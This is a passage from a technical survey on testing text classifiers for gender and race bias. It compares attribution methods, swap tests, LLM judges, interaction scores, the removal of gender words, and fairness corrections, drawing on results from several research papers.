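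Penalties on attribution scores reduced the effect of gender swaps less than a simpler remedy, adding swapped copies of the comments to the training data. In a comparison on BERT, the average effect of a gender swap was about 0.55 or 0.64 points with a penalty on input times gradient, depending on the norm, and about 0.49 with swapped copies. The difference was larger for race, where the effect was 1.47 or 2.76 points with the penalty and 0.55 with swapped copies. Training on swapped copies targets the behaviour that the swap test measures more directly than penalising attribution scores does.

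Combining the two reduced the gender effect to 0.37 points with one norm and to 0.001 with the other. The near-zero result calls for caution because a classifier that gives every comment the same probability also has no swap effect, and Wang and colleagues don't report the combined models' accuracy.

A penalty may also hide a classifier's reliance on gender words. Wang and colleagues cite earlier studies that deliberately trained models to give sensitive features low scores while still using them. The nurse classifier with its weights multiplied by five shows one way this can happen, since it would nearly satisfy a penalty on gradients. In a 2020 study, Botty Dimanov and colleagues found that such a penalty could conceal unfairness instead of removing it. Wang and colleagues attribute their better results to how they chose α. Dimanov and colleagues chose it by accuracy, while Wang and colleagues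 also considered measured fairness, which tends to rule out models whose bias is only hidden.

The penalised BERT models were scored again, using race examples only, to see whether attribution could still find the remaining bias. Occlusion and most L2-based methods correlated with swap effects about as well as before. Attention did much worse, especially in models trained with a penalty on attention, and integrated gradients became less useful after training with gradient-based penalties. A developer who has trained against one kind of score should therefore audit the result with another, and preferably with swaps.

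### A language model as the judge

A tester can skip attribution scores and ask a language model whether a prediction was biased. Wang and colleagues tried this on 4,000 toxicity predictions that Qwen3-4B had made for comments mentioning race, using Qwen3-4B itself and the larger GPT-OSS-120B as judges. In one version, the judge answered yes or no to whether stereotypes or bias had influenced the prediction. In the other, it chose the five words it considered most important to the prediction, and the team counted the prediction as biased if any of the five was a word for a racial group.

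The team compared the judges with a simple rule that flags the half of the predictions with the highest L2-norm gradient scores for racial terms. A good judge should flag predictions with large swap effects and leave those with small ones unflagged.

| Judge | Predictions flagged | Average swap effect in points, flagged | Average swap effect in points, not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, yes or no | 86 | 0.065 | 2.59 |
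| Qwen3-4B, five words | 2,063 | 3.55 | 1.49 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, yes or no | 399 | 4.42 | 2.35 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, five words | 2,153 | 3.33 | 1.65 |
| Gradient rule | 2,000 | 5.02 | 0.09 |

The predictions Qwen3-4B flagged in its yes-or-no answers were less sensitive to gender-word swaps than the rest. GPT-OSS-120B did better but missed many sensitive predictions. The gradient rule separated sensitive predictions from the others almost completely.

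The rule may owe much of its success to picking out uncertain predictions, because gradients shrink when a classifier is very confident, and a confident prediction barely moves in a swap test. A judge that sees only the comment and the answer can't tell how confident the classifier was. The judge also has to answer a different question, since a prediction can shift when "Black" replaces "white" even if no recognisable stereotype is involved. Both judges are open models from 2025, so the experiment doesn't show how well today's stronger models would do. The team also didn't repeat the experiment for gender.

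### What attribution adds to a swap test

Wang and colleagues judge attribution scores by how well they predict the result of a swap test. This is the right standard for anti-classification, but a tester who can run the swap test can get that result directly, without the scores.

Attribution doesn't save much computation either, since a swap between two genders takes only one more run of the classifier. On race comments, the team measured 0.026 seconds for a gradient explanation on BERT and 0.237 seconds on Qwen3-4B. Occlusion took 0.330 seconds on BERT and 4.204 seconds on Qwen3-4B. Integrated gradients needed about 100 gigabytes of memory on Qwen3-4B.

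Attribution scores are more useful where swapping the gender word produces nonsense, as in "the first woman to lead the department". Gradient methods don't change the sentence, so a tester can at least see whether "woman" scored unusually high and then examine the case by hand. Scores can also help divide a swap's effect among several words, although changing the words one at a time does this too.

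The main potential advantage of attribution scores is finding words that nobody thought to list. Wang and colleagues did not test this, because they used only the scores of listed words. GECOBench comes closer because its methods had to score whole sentences, and words other than the altered ones often received most of the total score. A tester who uses attribution scores to look for unexpected words will probably have many candidates to check, some of them real proxies and others artefacts of the method.

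Brandl and colleagues' word lists contain one such candidate. In the classifier trained on data in which every nurse was a woman, "elizabeth" was among the words that counted most against "nurse" in women's biographies, with a score of −0.1. A list of pronouns and titles would not include it, and its score is negative even though the planted bias would be expected to make a woman's name count toward "nurse". Replacing "Elizabeth" with other women's names, and then with men's, would show whether the classifier responds to the gender of the name or to something else about it.

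## Why bias cannot always be assigned to single words

Attribution scores and swap results can disagree even when the attribution method works as designed. A classifier may respond to several gender words that give the same information, or to a gender word only when some other word is present. No method that gives each word a single score can fully describe such a classifier.

### Several words with the same signal

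Most biographies indicate their subject's gender more than once. Suppose a classifier gives "nurse" a score of 0.9 if the text contains at least one of "she", "her" and "Nancy", and 0.5 if it contains none of them. If a biography contains all three, deleting any one of them leaves the other two in place, so the score stays at 0.9 and occlusion gives each word a zero. But deleting all three lowers the score by 0.4.

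Shapley values avoid the zeros because they average over every order in which the words could be added. Whichever of the three words is added first raises the score by 0.4, and the other two add nothing. Each word comes first in a third of the orders, so its Shapley value is 0.4/3, or about 0.133. The values correctly sum to 0.4, but each one shrinks as more words carry the same signal. With eight interchangeable gender words, each value would be 0.05, and a word such as "hospital" that adds 0.1 on its own would rank above all of them.

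The remedy is to treat the gender words as a group *G* and delete or swap them together:

group score = f(x) − f(x without G) = 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4

The tester's list has to include every word in the text that signals gender. If it contains only pronouns, "Nancy" alone keeps the score at 0.9 and the test doesn't detect the classifier's reliance on gender.

Scoring words in groups is an established idea. *Correlation-Aware Feature Attribution Based Explainable AI* (2025) proposes it for near-duplicates such as synonyms, because splitting credit among them can obscure the signal. Boyle, Cheng and colleagues (2025) present *CafGa*, a tool that lets users choose the groups. Participants in their study found these explanations more useful than those from two methods that form groups automatically.

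Redundancy also makes the ranking of gender words unstable. "She" and "her" tend to occur in the same biographies, so the training data hardly determine how to divide the weight between them. One classifier may give "she" a weight of 1.2 and "her" zero, and another, trained on the same data from a different random start, may do the reverse. The two classifiers make the same predictions for every text that contains both words or neither.

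Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, give a computer-checked proof that no ranking of correlated features can simultaneously reflect each trained model, stay the same across retrainings and put every feature in order. In their survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had importance rankings that changed between retrainings. They recommend averaging importance scores over at least 25 retrained models and reporting ties where features are interchangeable.

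The result concerns the order of features within a correlated group, so it poses a limited problem for gender-word tests. In the example, "she" and "her" have a combined weight of 1.2 in both classifiers. Someone auditing a single finished classifier also doesn't need the scores to stay the same after retraining. The result matters more to a developer who deletes only the top-ranked gender word from the training data, because the retrained classifier can use another one.

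### Words that matter only together

Now suppose the probability of "nurse" is 0.7 if a text contains both "she" and "surgery", and 0.4 otherwise. This classifier tends to label women who work in surgery as nurses. "She" adds 0.3 if "surgery" is already there and nothing if it isn't, so its Shapley value is 0.15. The same calculation gives "surgery" 0.15. A word that has nothing to do with gender thus receives half the credit for a gender effect. Occlusion gives each word 0.3 because deleting either one removes the whole effect, so the two scores add up to twice the actual change.

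A better way of dividing the credit would not solve the problem. You, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *Sum-of-Parts*, judge a set of scores by how well it predicts the effect of inserting each possible subset of the features. If "she" scores *a* and "surgery" scores *b*, the total error in this example is

|a| + |b| + |0.3 − a − b|

The first two terms are the errors for inserting one word alone, which should have no effect, and the third is the error for inserting both. The total is at least 0.3 for every choice of *a* and *b*. Giving the pair a single score of 0.3, and each word alone a score of zero, brings the total error to zero. You et al. prove a general version for networks whose output is a sum of contributions from single features. Such networks always make errors on certain functions where features act jointly. In their calculations, the smallest possible error grew quickly with the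 number of features. With the right groups of features, the error can be zero.

Interaction scores put this remedy into practice by giving credit to combinations of words. For two words, the basic quantity is

Δ = f(both) − f(only "she") − f(only "surgery") + f(neither) = 0.7 − 0.4 − 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.3

If the words simply added their separate effects, Δ would be zero.

In a longer text, Δ may depend on which other words are present. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) averages it over all orders of adding the words, much as the Shapley value does for single words. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) gives a closed formula, which for pairs in a text of *n* words is

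φ_ij = (2/n) Σ_T Δ_ij(T) / C(n − 1, |T|)

where *T* runs over all sets of the other words and C(n − 1, |T|) is the number of ways to choose |T| items from n − 1. Each single word scores the change it makes when added to an empty text. In the surgery example, the pair scores 0.3 and each word scores zero.

In the same index, a negative pair score means that the two words partly duplicate each other. In the first example, "she", "her" and "Nancy" each score 0.4, and each of the three pairs scores −0.267, which brings the total back to 0.4.

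Some interaction indices assign scores that do not add up to the total change. *Faith-Shap* (2022) points out that this is true of the older Shapley interaction index. For a change of 0.3, that index would give "she" and "surgery" 0.15 each and the pair another 0.3, which adds up to 0.6.

The main obstacle is the amount of computation, since a 72-word biography has 2,556 pairs of words and 59,640 triples. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, put the practical limit of earlier interaction methods at about 20 features. Their own method handles about 1,000 by assuming that only a few combinations matter and that most of those are small. It masks words in designed patterns and infers from the outputs which combinations are responsible. In the film review sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", one of the paper's examples, SPEX attributes positive sentiment to "never" and "fails"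 as a pair, while single-word methods attribute it to each word separately.

The method still needs well over 10,000 model runs for a 72-word text at the settings Kang and colleagues used. According to *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026), a later version called ProxySPEX reaches similar accuracy with a tenth of the runs. The paper also casts doubt on whether the output matches how people think, because the human annotations used to check it list individual words, not combinations.

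A tester who cares only about gender can avoid most of this work by measuring the effect of a full gender swap, deleting one neutral word, and measuring the effect again. In the example, deleting "surgery" reduces the swap effect from 0.3 to zero. Each neutral word requires two more runs, so a 72-word biography requires fewer than 150.

### Necessary words and sufficient words

"She" is important to both of these invented classifiers, but in different ways. In the redundancy example, any one gender word is sufficient to produce the high score, but none is necessary. In the surgery example, "she" is necessary but not sufficient. *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers* (Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues, 2022) gives each word a separate score for necessity and for sufficiency.

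For a text that the classifier assigns to class *y*, consider similar texts *c*. The necessity and sufficiency of word *i* are the probabilities

N = P(f(c with word i replaced) ≠ y | c contains word i and f(c) = y)

S = P(f(c with word i put in) = y | c lacks word i and f(c) ≠ y)

A word has high necessity if replacing it usually changes the prediction, and high sufficiency if putting it into a text usually produces the prediction. For a good hate speech detector, "women" should have high necessity in "I hate women", because "I hate oranges" isn't hate speech. It should have low sufficiency, because mentioning women isn't hateful in itself.

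To estimate a word's necessity and sufficiency scores, Balkır and colleagues mask random subsets of the words in a text and let a language model fill the gaps. The masked words always include the word being scored when they estimate necessity, and never include it when they estimate sufficiency. They trained the language model only on harmless texts because it might otherwise complete a sentence about women with an insult, and the classifier would then react to the insult rather than to "women".

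Necessity and sufficiency were measured for six BERT classifiers on plainly hateful test sentences about women and Muslims. In one classifier, "women" had a necessity of 0.82 and a sufficiency of 0.29, while "Muslims" had 0.89 and 0.81. The high sufficiency of "Muslims" pointed to a real fault. On separate test sentences that mention a group neutrally or kindly, the classifier flagged 2% of those about women and 78% of those about Muslims.

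A single score can miss such a fault. Two of the classifiers, trained to detect abusive language on different datasets, had nearly the same average SHAP score for "Muslims":

| Training data | SHAP | Necessity | Sufficiency | Harmless mentions of Muslims flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founta 2018 | 0.39 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 78% |
| Davidson 2017 | 0.37 | 0.83 | 0.41 | 22% |

An anti-classification test should replace a gendered word with the corresponding word of another gender. Necessity then measures how often changing "she" to "he" removes the prediction "nurse", and sufficiency measures how often changing "he" to "she" produces it. The classifier violates the rule if either score is above zero. But both scores still describe one word at a time. In the redundancy example, replacing only "she" never changes the prediction, so the group has to be replaced together here as well.

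### Effects that cancel in an average

Suppose an auditor measures how much the word "she" changes a classifier's score for the correct occupation in 100 women's biographies. The word lowers the score for "surgeon" by 0.2 in the 50 surgeons' biographies and raises the score for "nurse" by 0.2 in the 50 nurses' biographies. Its average effect is zero, although it changed the score considerably in every biography.

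Averaging over classes is even worse, because the probabilities of the 28 occupations add up to one both before and after "she" is deleted, so the changes always average to zero.

A word's score can vary widely between sentences even when its average is close to zero. In one of Balkır and colleagues' classifiers, "women" had an average SHAP score of −0.07 with a standard deviation of 0.21, so its scores in individual sentences were often much further from zero than the average.

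Auditors can keep opposite effects from cancelling out by reporting signed averages separately for each occupation and gender, along with an average of absolute values. Random noise doesn't cancel out in absolute values either, so a gender word's average absolute value means little until the auditor compares it with the average for neutral words.

Effects can also cancel within a group. If "she" raises a score by 0.2 and "Nancy" lowers it by 0.2, deleting both leaves the score unchanged. Deleting each word separately would reveal both effects, so it is worth running single-word tests as well as group tests.

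### What replaces a deleted pronoun

Every score that compares a text with and without a word depends on what takes the word's place. Suppose a classifier gives a biography containing "she" a 0.50 probability of "surgeon". The score of "she" is 0.50 minus the probability after the replacement:

| Replacement for "she" | Probability of "surgeon" | Score of "she" |
|---|---|---|
| "he" | 0.70 | −0.20 |
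| nothing | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| "they" | 0.60 | −0.10 |
| a mask token | 0.40 | +0.10 |

A mask token is a placeholder that language models such as BERT learn to fill in during their initial training. Using one here even reverses the sign of the score. All four scores are correct, but they measure different things, and only the first measures the effect of changing the person's gender from female to male.

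No replacement for a word is completely neutral. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) explains that the value standing for "missing" must itself be a possible input. In a bag-of-words model, a zero for "she" is meant to show that the information is absent, but most men's biographies also have a zero there, so the classifier may have learned to treat it as evidence of a man.

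Researchers disagree about mask tokens. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) uses them on the grounds that they remove a word's meaning without making the input unusual. Balkır and colleagues object that a sentence with a mask is normal input for the original language model but not for the classifier that developers later train from it. Their objection is convincing for ordinary classifiers, whose second round of training rarely includes masks.

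Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, study the distortion that placeholders cause. They compare how often a model predicts each class on full inputs and on inputs with random parts blanked out. If blanking were neutral, the proportions would stay about the same, but models often drift towards one class. One of their image classifiers drifted towards "healthy" even when the tumour was still visible. Without changing the model, they adjust its logits *z* with a simple formula, Wz + b, choosing *W* and *b* so that predictions on blanked inputs match those on full ones. This consistently reduced the drift, including in a Llama model that answered medical questions with some words replaced. In a gender test, the adjustment should be fitted on neutral words only, because fitting it on blanked gender words would make it remove the effect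 being tested.

Another option is to have a language model generate natural replacements for a word and average the classifier's output over them. In *Double Trouble*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) found a serious flaw in this method. If the missing word is easy to predict, the language model mostly puts the same word back, so the word's score is near zero however much the classifier depends on it. In the phrase "stepping stone", BERT predicted "stepping" with a probability of 0.98. The score for "stepping" stayed near zero even after the team randomised the weights in the classifier's last layer.

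Pronouns in a biography are very easy to guess. Suppose the classifier gives "nurse" 0.9 with "she" and 0.5 with "he", and the language model, given the rest of the text, assigns a probability of 0.98 to "she" and 0.02 to "he". The weighted average output is 0.98 × 0.9 + 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.892, so "she" scores 0.9 − 0.892 = 0.008, although swapping it for "he" would change the output by 0.4. Pham and colleagues found no evidence that this averaging method is better than plain deletion for single words.

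The simplest solution for gender words is to swap all of them at once. To measure the effect of removing gender information, a tester needs several neutral versions of the text and should trust the result only if it is roughly the same across them.

### Gender information at other positions

A transformer mixes information between tokens, so in its later layers the numbers at the position of "patient" no longer describe only that word. Suppose that after the first layer they are 70% "patient" and 30% "she", and that the last layer gives this position an attention weight of 1 and the position of "she" a weight of 0. Attention rollout multiplies the weights of the two layers, which gives "she" 0.3.

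*On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) used gradients to measure this mixing and found that it is heavy, although some trace of the original word survives at each position. Most of the mixing is between nearby words, and distant words become relevant only in the last layers. The paper also proves that when a text has more tokens than an attention unit has internal dimensions, different attention weights can produce exactly the same output. Each attention unit in standard BERT has 64 dimensions, fewer than the 72 tokens in the median biography.

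Inside the network, information from one word can pass to other positions, so a score for a position is not a score for the word that started there. Editing the input avoids this problem, because removing "she" from the text also removes whatever it would have passed on.

### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Some of these problems share a mathematical cause. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a limit on every attribution method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the change in the model's output from the baseline. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

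The theorem treats the use of scores as a test with two answers. For example, a user may look at a feature's score and decide whether the output changes when that feature changes slightly. The test's sensitivity is the probability that it detects a change when there is one, and its specificity is the probability that it reports no change when there is none. Both are worst-case probabilities over all the models the user considers possible.

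The theorem has two assumptions. The first is that the feature can vary continuously around its current value, and that the baseline includes values outside the range the user is asking about. The second is that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with simple straight-line behaviour outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the second assumption. The conclusion is

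specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A user who ignores the scores and tosses a coin reaches this limit, with a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.5 each, so no rule for reading the scores can guarantee better results than guessing.

A model f with one input, whose baseline is 0 and current value is 1, shows why. Completeness requires the score to equal f(1) − f(0), so if f(0) = 0.2 and f(1) = 0.6, the score is 0.4. The score is the same whether f is flat between 0.9 and 1 or jumps from 0.3 to 0.6 there. If f(0) is 0.6 instead, the score is zero, even if f makes that jump. The score depends on behaviour far from the current value, but the user wanted to know about behaviour nearby. The proof constructs such pairs of models for any feature and any two behaviours the user wants to tell apart, and Bilodeau and colleagues extend it to groups of features.

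The theorem rules out a guarantee that SHAP scores are correct for every model in a rich class, but the scores for "she" may still be correct for a particular model. Attribution may also be more reliable on the models that training produces. For linear models, including the logits of a bag-of-words classifier, these methods recover the behaviour exactly. Measuring how often attribution works in practice requires experiments like those in the previous section.

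Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, but none on text. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all of them. Gradients and LIME, which the theorem doesn't cover, sometimes did much better on tables but not on images.

The proof's assumptions also fit words imperfectly. A bag-of-words input has no values between 0 and 1. A neural network's embeddings are continuous, but a slightly altered embedding of "she" isn't a word, and a tester wants to know the effect of replacing "she" with "he". Bilodeau and colleagues expect the proof to extend to discrete features with more than a few possible values, which would include a position in a sentence that many words could fill.

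Even so, the theorem shows that the baseline should match the alternative the user cares about, because scores are unreliable when the two differ. Using the gender-swapped text as the baseline, as described earlier for integrated gradients, guarantees that the scores add up to the correct total, but the way that total is divided among the words can still have all the problems above.

Bilodeau and colleagues propose stating the question precisely and answering it by running the model on the relevant inputs. For continuous features, this can take many runs. They estimate that it takes about 20,000 to detect, with 90% sensitivity, whether a fairly smooth model responds to small changes in ten features. Testing a gender swap takes far fewer, because there is only one alternative to try.

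### Why the word mattered

Even a correct score doesn't show why a word influences a classifier. Suppose that deleting "she" lowers the output of three classifiers by 0.2. The first has learned that nurses are usually women. The second produces a lower output for incomplete sentences, and deleting "she" leaves "graduated from Lehigh University" without a subject. The third predicts ovarian cancer from medical notes, where the patient's sex is relevant. The score is the same for all three, but only the first shows the kind of bias most people would object to.

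Swapping the gender words distinguishes the second classifier from the others, because only its output stays the same. No further calculation can distinguish the first from the third, because both respond to gender and differ in whether they should.

Balkır and colleagues also point out, in their review of explanation methods and fairness, that gender and occupation are correlated in the world, so a representative dataset will contain that correlation too. Researchers often describe unwanted correlations as accidents of the training data, but better data would not remove this one, so someone has to decide that a classifier should not reproduce it.

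People may also draw the wrong conclusion from the scores. The review's example is a hate speech detector that is biased against a dialect because it flags slurs that members of a group have reclaimed. A user who doesn't know about this use of the words would see high scores on slurs and think the detector was working well. Low scores can also mislead, since developers can train a model to show low scores on words it still uses.

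The usual check for bias is whether a model relies on words such as gendered pronouns. Balkır and colleagues compare this check to "fairness through unawareness", the much-criticised idea that a system is fair if it is not given the protected attribute.

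## Gender information that remains after the gender words are removed

Fairness through unawareness is easy to try on biographies because a developer can delete the gender words before training. In 2019, De-Arteaga and colleagues did this for all three of their occupation classifiers, removing first names, pronouns and titles. A classifier that only receives text without gender words automatically satisfies the weak form of anti-classification, because two biographies that differ only in those words become identical once they are removed. In this experiment, the classifiers' error rates still differed between men and women.

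### What unequal recognition does to a group

For an occupation *y*, the true positive rate gap is

Gap_y = P(ŷ = y | woman, occupation y) − P(ŷ = y | man, occupation y)

The unscrubbed bag-of-words classifier recognised 54.5% of female surgeons and 71% of male surgeons, a gap of −16.5 percentage points. This gap accounts for the fall in women's share from 14.6% of all surgeons to 11.6% of those recognised. Out of 10,000 surgeons, 1,460 would be women and 8,540 men. The classifier would recognise 796 of the women and 6,063 of the men, so women would make up 11.6% of the 6,859 recognised surgeons.

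The same calculation works for any occupation:

(women/men among the recognised) = (women/men in the occupation) × (women's rate/men's rate)

For surgeons the last factor is 0.545/0.71, or about 0.77. De-Arteaga and colleagues prove that whenever the rarer gender in an occupation also has the lower true positive rate, it makes up a smaller share of the people correctly recognised than of the occupation itself. Their classifiers mostly did worse on whichever gender was rarer in an occupation.

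Repeated use makes the loss larger. If a second classifier with the same two rates processed only the surgeons the first had recognised, the share of women would fall from 11.6% to 9.2%. De-Arteaga and colleagues simulated ten such rounds with their recurrent network. They let the gap between the two rates widen as a gender became rarer, and the imbalances grew. The simulation is simplified because it assumes that nobody new enters the profession between rounds.

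### What scrubbing changed

Scrubbing hardly changed the classifiers' accuracy. The gaps shrank, but they still followed the gender balance of the occupations. These are the correlations between an occupation's gap and its share of women:

| Classifier | With gender words | Without gender words |
|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Averaged word embeddings | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Recurrent neural network | 0.82 | 0.74 |

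The correlations in the table show that the scrubbed classifiers still tended to favour whichever gender was more common in an occupation. This is consistent with the finding that the gaps shrank, because halving every gap would leave the correlations unchanged.

De-Arteaga and colleagues compare removing gender words to hiding musicians behind a curtain at orchestra auditions. The sound of candidates' shoes can still reveal their gender to the jury, so orchestras also roll out a carpet or ask candidates to take their shoes off.

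*How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* (Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov, 2022) reports a similar result for a newer language model, RoBERTa, trained on the same biographies. Its longer list of scrubbed words also included "husband" and "wife", two of the most obvious proxies. Scrubbing the training data lowered the correlation only from 0.76 to 0.70.

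Balancing the training data had a much larger effect than scrubbing. Orgad and colleagues discarded training biographies until each occupation had as many women as men, which lowered the correlation to 0.32 without deleting any words from the remaining biographies. Balancing weakens the link between gender and occupation in the training data whichever words indicate gender, while scrubbing removes only the words on a list. Scrubbing works best when those words cause most of the errors, as they did when Brandl and colleagues made every nurse in the training data a woman.

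A developer who removes gender words from the training data also has to remove them from every text the classifier later receives. De-Arteaga and colleagues trained a recurrent network without gender words, then tested it on biographies that still contained them. It gave more attention to "she" than the network trained with the word did, although they had expected it to ignore a word absent from its training data. They attribute this to the word embeddings, which come from a much larger collection of text and place "she" near words that do occur in the training data. This can't happen in a bag-of-words classifier, because a word that never occurs in training gets no weight.

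### Guessing gender from what is left

Suppose that, within each occupation, the scrubbed biographies of women and men followed exactly the same distribution:

P(text | woman, occupation y) = P(text | man, occupation y)

If the texts no longer differed by gender after scrubbing, any classifier that receives only the text would recognise women and men at the same rate, apart from chance variation. A clear gap after scrubbing therefore shows that the texts still differ by gender.

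De-Arteaga and colleagues confirmed this by training new classifiers to predict gender from scrubbed biographies. They used 1,000 biographies of women and 1,000 of men from each of the 21 occupations that had at least that many in the training data, so that occupation did not predict gender. The bag-of-words classifier was right 65.5% of the time and the recurrent network 68.2%, compared with 50% for guessing. These figures are lower bounds on the gender information in the text, because a stronger model might find more. Deleting every word that correlates with gender isn't feasible, since so much of the vocabulary correlates with it at least slightly.

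The team suggests that the difference may arise because women and men describe themselves differently or because they have different specialities within the same occupation. The second possibility complicates the search for proxies. If female surgeons more often work in a field whose vocabulary overlaps with that of other physicians, a classifier will miss more of them even if no word is a proxy for gender.

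Two papers from 2026 study the same question in other kinds of documents. *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters* examines letters with anonymised applicant names, and *Fairness Beyond Anonymization* examines demographic leakage in German résumés written by language models.

An audit that changes only the name, like the Japanese experiment by Hoffstedde and colleagues, can't detect gender information that leaks through other parts of a résumé. Removing names from real résumés would probably reduce a gender effect by less than it did in that experiment, because other cues would remain.

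None of this shows that an occupation classifier makes any use of the remaining gender information.

### Looking for proxies with attention weights

De-Arteaga and colleagues looked for evidence in the attention weights that their recurrent network used proxies for gender. To find candidate proxies, they first added up the attention each word received, over all the test biographies, in the network that predicts gender from scrubbed text. Across several training runs, the words with the highest totals were consistently "women", "husband", "mother", "woman" and "female", in that order.

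The researchers then compared two occupation classifiers, one trained with gender words and one without. The one trained without them gave "women" larger attention weights in all 28 occupations. The weights for the other candidate proxies shifted similarly, though the shift was smaller for "husband" than for "women". The researchers concluded that a classifier trained without gender words probably relies on proxies instead.

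That may well be true, but the comparison is weak evidence for it because the attention weights in a text always add up to one. Suppose "she" and "her" together receive 20% of the attention in a biography, and "women" receives 4%. If the two pronouns are removed and the other words keep their relative weights, "women" rises to 5% even if the network has learned nothing new about it. To rule this out, the team would have to show that the weight on "women" grew by a larger proportion than the weights on neutral words, and they report no such comparison.

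Adding up attention over many texts also favours common words over rare ones that reveal just as much about gender. An attention weight doesn't show how the network uses a word, either. "Women" may refer to a doctor's patients or a historian's subject, in which case it is evidence of the person's occupation. A more direct test would replace "husband" with "spouse" or "mother" with "parent" in scrubbed biographies and count how many predictions change.

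### Differences among women

Comparing the average woman with the average man also hides differences within each group. Some women's biographies use wording typical of women in the dataset, and others read more like the men's. In *Social Norm Bias*, Cheng et al. (2021) tested whether occupation classifiers treat women differently depending on this wording, and called any such difference social norm bias.

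To measure how typical a text is, they trained a "norm scorer", a simple classifier that estimates from a scrubbed biography whether its subject uses "she" or "he". They weighted the training texts so that women and men counted equally within each occupation, which prevents the scorer from relying on occupation. It was right 68% of the time. Its word weights also agreed fairly well with American students' ratings of 600 words from feminine to masculine (rank correlation 0.68).

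For the women in each occupation, Cheng and Mackey calculated the rank correlation *r* between the norm score and the probability that an occupation classifier gives to the correct occupation. A negative *r* for surgeons would mean that the more typically feminine a female surgeon's biography is, the less confident the classifier tends to be that she is a surgeon. They then calculated the correlation ρ between *r* and the share of women in each occupation. A high ρ means that feminine wording tends to go with lower probabilities in occupations dominated by men and higher ones in occupations dominated by women.

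The occupation classifiers were trained on scrubbed text, and the team also applied various fairness corrections. One leaves the classifier unchanged and sets a different decision threshold for each gender so that the true positive rates match. Another gives women and men equal weight within each occupation during training. A third, adversarial training, penalises the classifier if a second model can infer a person's gender from the classifier's predictions. The gap in this table is the root mean square of the gaps across all occupations, so larger gaps count more.

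| Classifier and correction | Gap | ρ, all words | ρ, task-irrelevant words only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words, separate thresholds | 0 | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Bag of words, adversarial training | 0.14 | 0.41 | 0.04 |
| Word embeddings, separate thresholds | 0 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Word embeddings, equal weighting | 0.061 | 0.77 | 0.32 |
| Word embeddings, adversarial training | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.13 |
| BERT, separate thresholds | 0 | 0.46 | −0.04 |
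| BERT, equal weighting | 0.11 | 0.46 | 0.08 |

Separate thresholds removed the gap completely but had no effect on social norm bias, because they don't change the order of scores within a gender. Suppose a classifier gives four female surgeons probabilities of 0.7, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3, with the lowest score going to the most typically feminine biography. Lowering the threshold for women from 0.5 to 0.35 raises their recognition rate from 50% to 75%, which may match the rate for men. The classifier still misses the fourth woman, and the cause of her low score remains. Adversarial training, by contrast, produced the lowest values of ρ for the bag-of-words and embedding classifiers but also the largest gaps.

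Some words that are typical of one gender are also good evidence of an occupation. The norm scorer rates "computer" as weakly masculine, but a classifier should be allowed to use it to recognise a software engineer. Cheng and Mackey therefore repeated the analysis without such words. They count a word as relevant to an occupation if it is significantly more common in the biographies of women in that occupation than in those of other women, and also more common in the biographies of men in that occupation than in those of other men. Without separate comparisons for women and men, "mother" might look relevant to nursing just because most nurses are women.

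About 40% of the words counted as irrelevant to any given occupation under a chi-squared test of every word against every occupation, corrected for the large number of tests. New norm scorers that used only these words were right 61% of the time on average.

Cheng and Mackey describe the results, shown in the last column of the table, as the same trends as before, only weaker. This fits the word-embedding classifiers but not BERT, whose correlations are close to zero. For BERT, most of the original effect may have come from words that a good classifier should use.

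Where the correlation remains, it doesn't prove that the classifier responds to the irrelevant words. If more of a biography's 72 words describe family, fewer can describe surgery, so the low score may come from the missing surgical terms. Rewriting the family details while keeping the professional ones unchanged would separate the two explanations. The correlation ρ also doesn't measure how much probability a woman loses.

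### Reversing the association

Another way to test reliance on gender is to train a classifier on data where gender predicts occupation, then test it on data where that prediction is always wrong. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) did this with ten pairs of occupations, one mostly male and one mostly female in each pair. They built two training sets for each pair, one where 99% of people had the typical gender for their occupation and one where 80% did. In the test set nobody did, so for the physician and nurse pair, every physician was a woman and every nurse was a man.

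With ordinary training, the classifiers averaged 43.35% accuracy, which is worse than chance. Accuracy was much lower when the two occupations were similar, averaging 28.3% for the five most similar pairs and 58.4% for the five least similar. It was 8.4% for attorney and paralegal and 35.0% for physician and nurse, but 77.3% for rapper and paralegal. Gender seems to matter most when the rest of the text doesn't clearly indicate the occupation.

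The team compared this with invariant risk minimisation, a training method that favours patterns which hold equally well in every training set. It minimises

Σ_e [R_e(f) + λ · (∂R_e(w·f)/∂w)²], with the derivative taken at w = 1

Here R_e is the average loss of the classifier *f* on training set *e*, *w* multiplies all its scores, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A classifier that relies on gender would do better with larger scores in the 99% set, where gender is a very reliable clue, than in the 80% set. It is penalized because no single scale suits both sets, whereas one scale can suit both if the classifier relies on job descriptions. This method raised average accuracy on the reversed data to 78.78%, and accuracy improved for all ten pairs.

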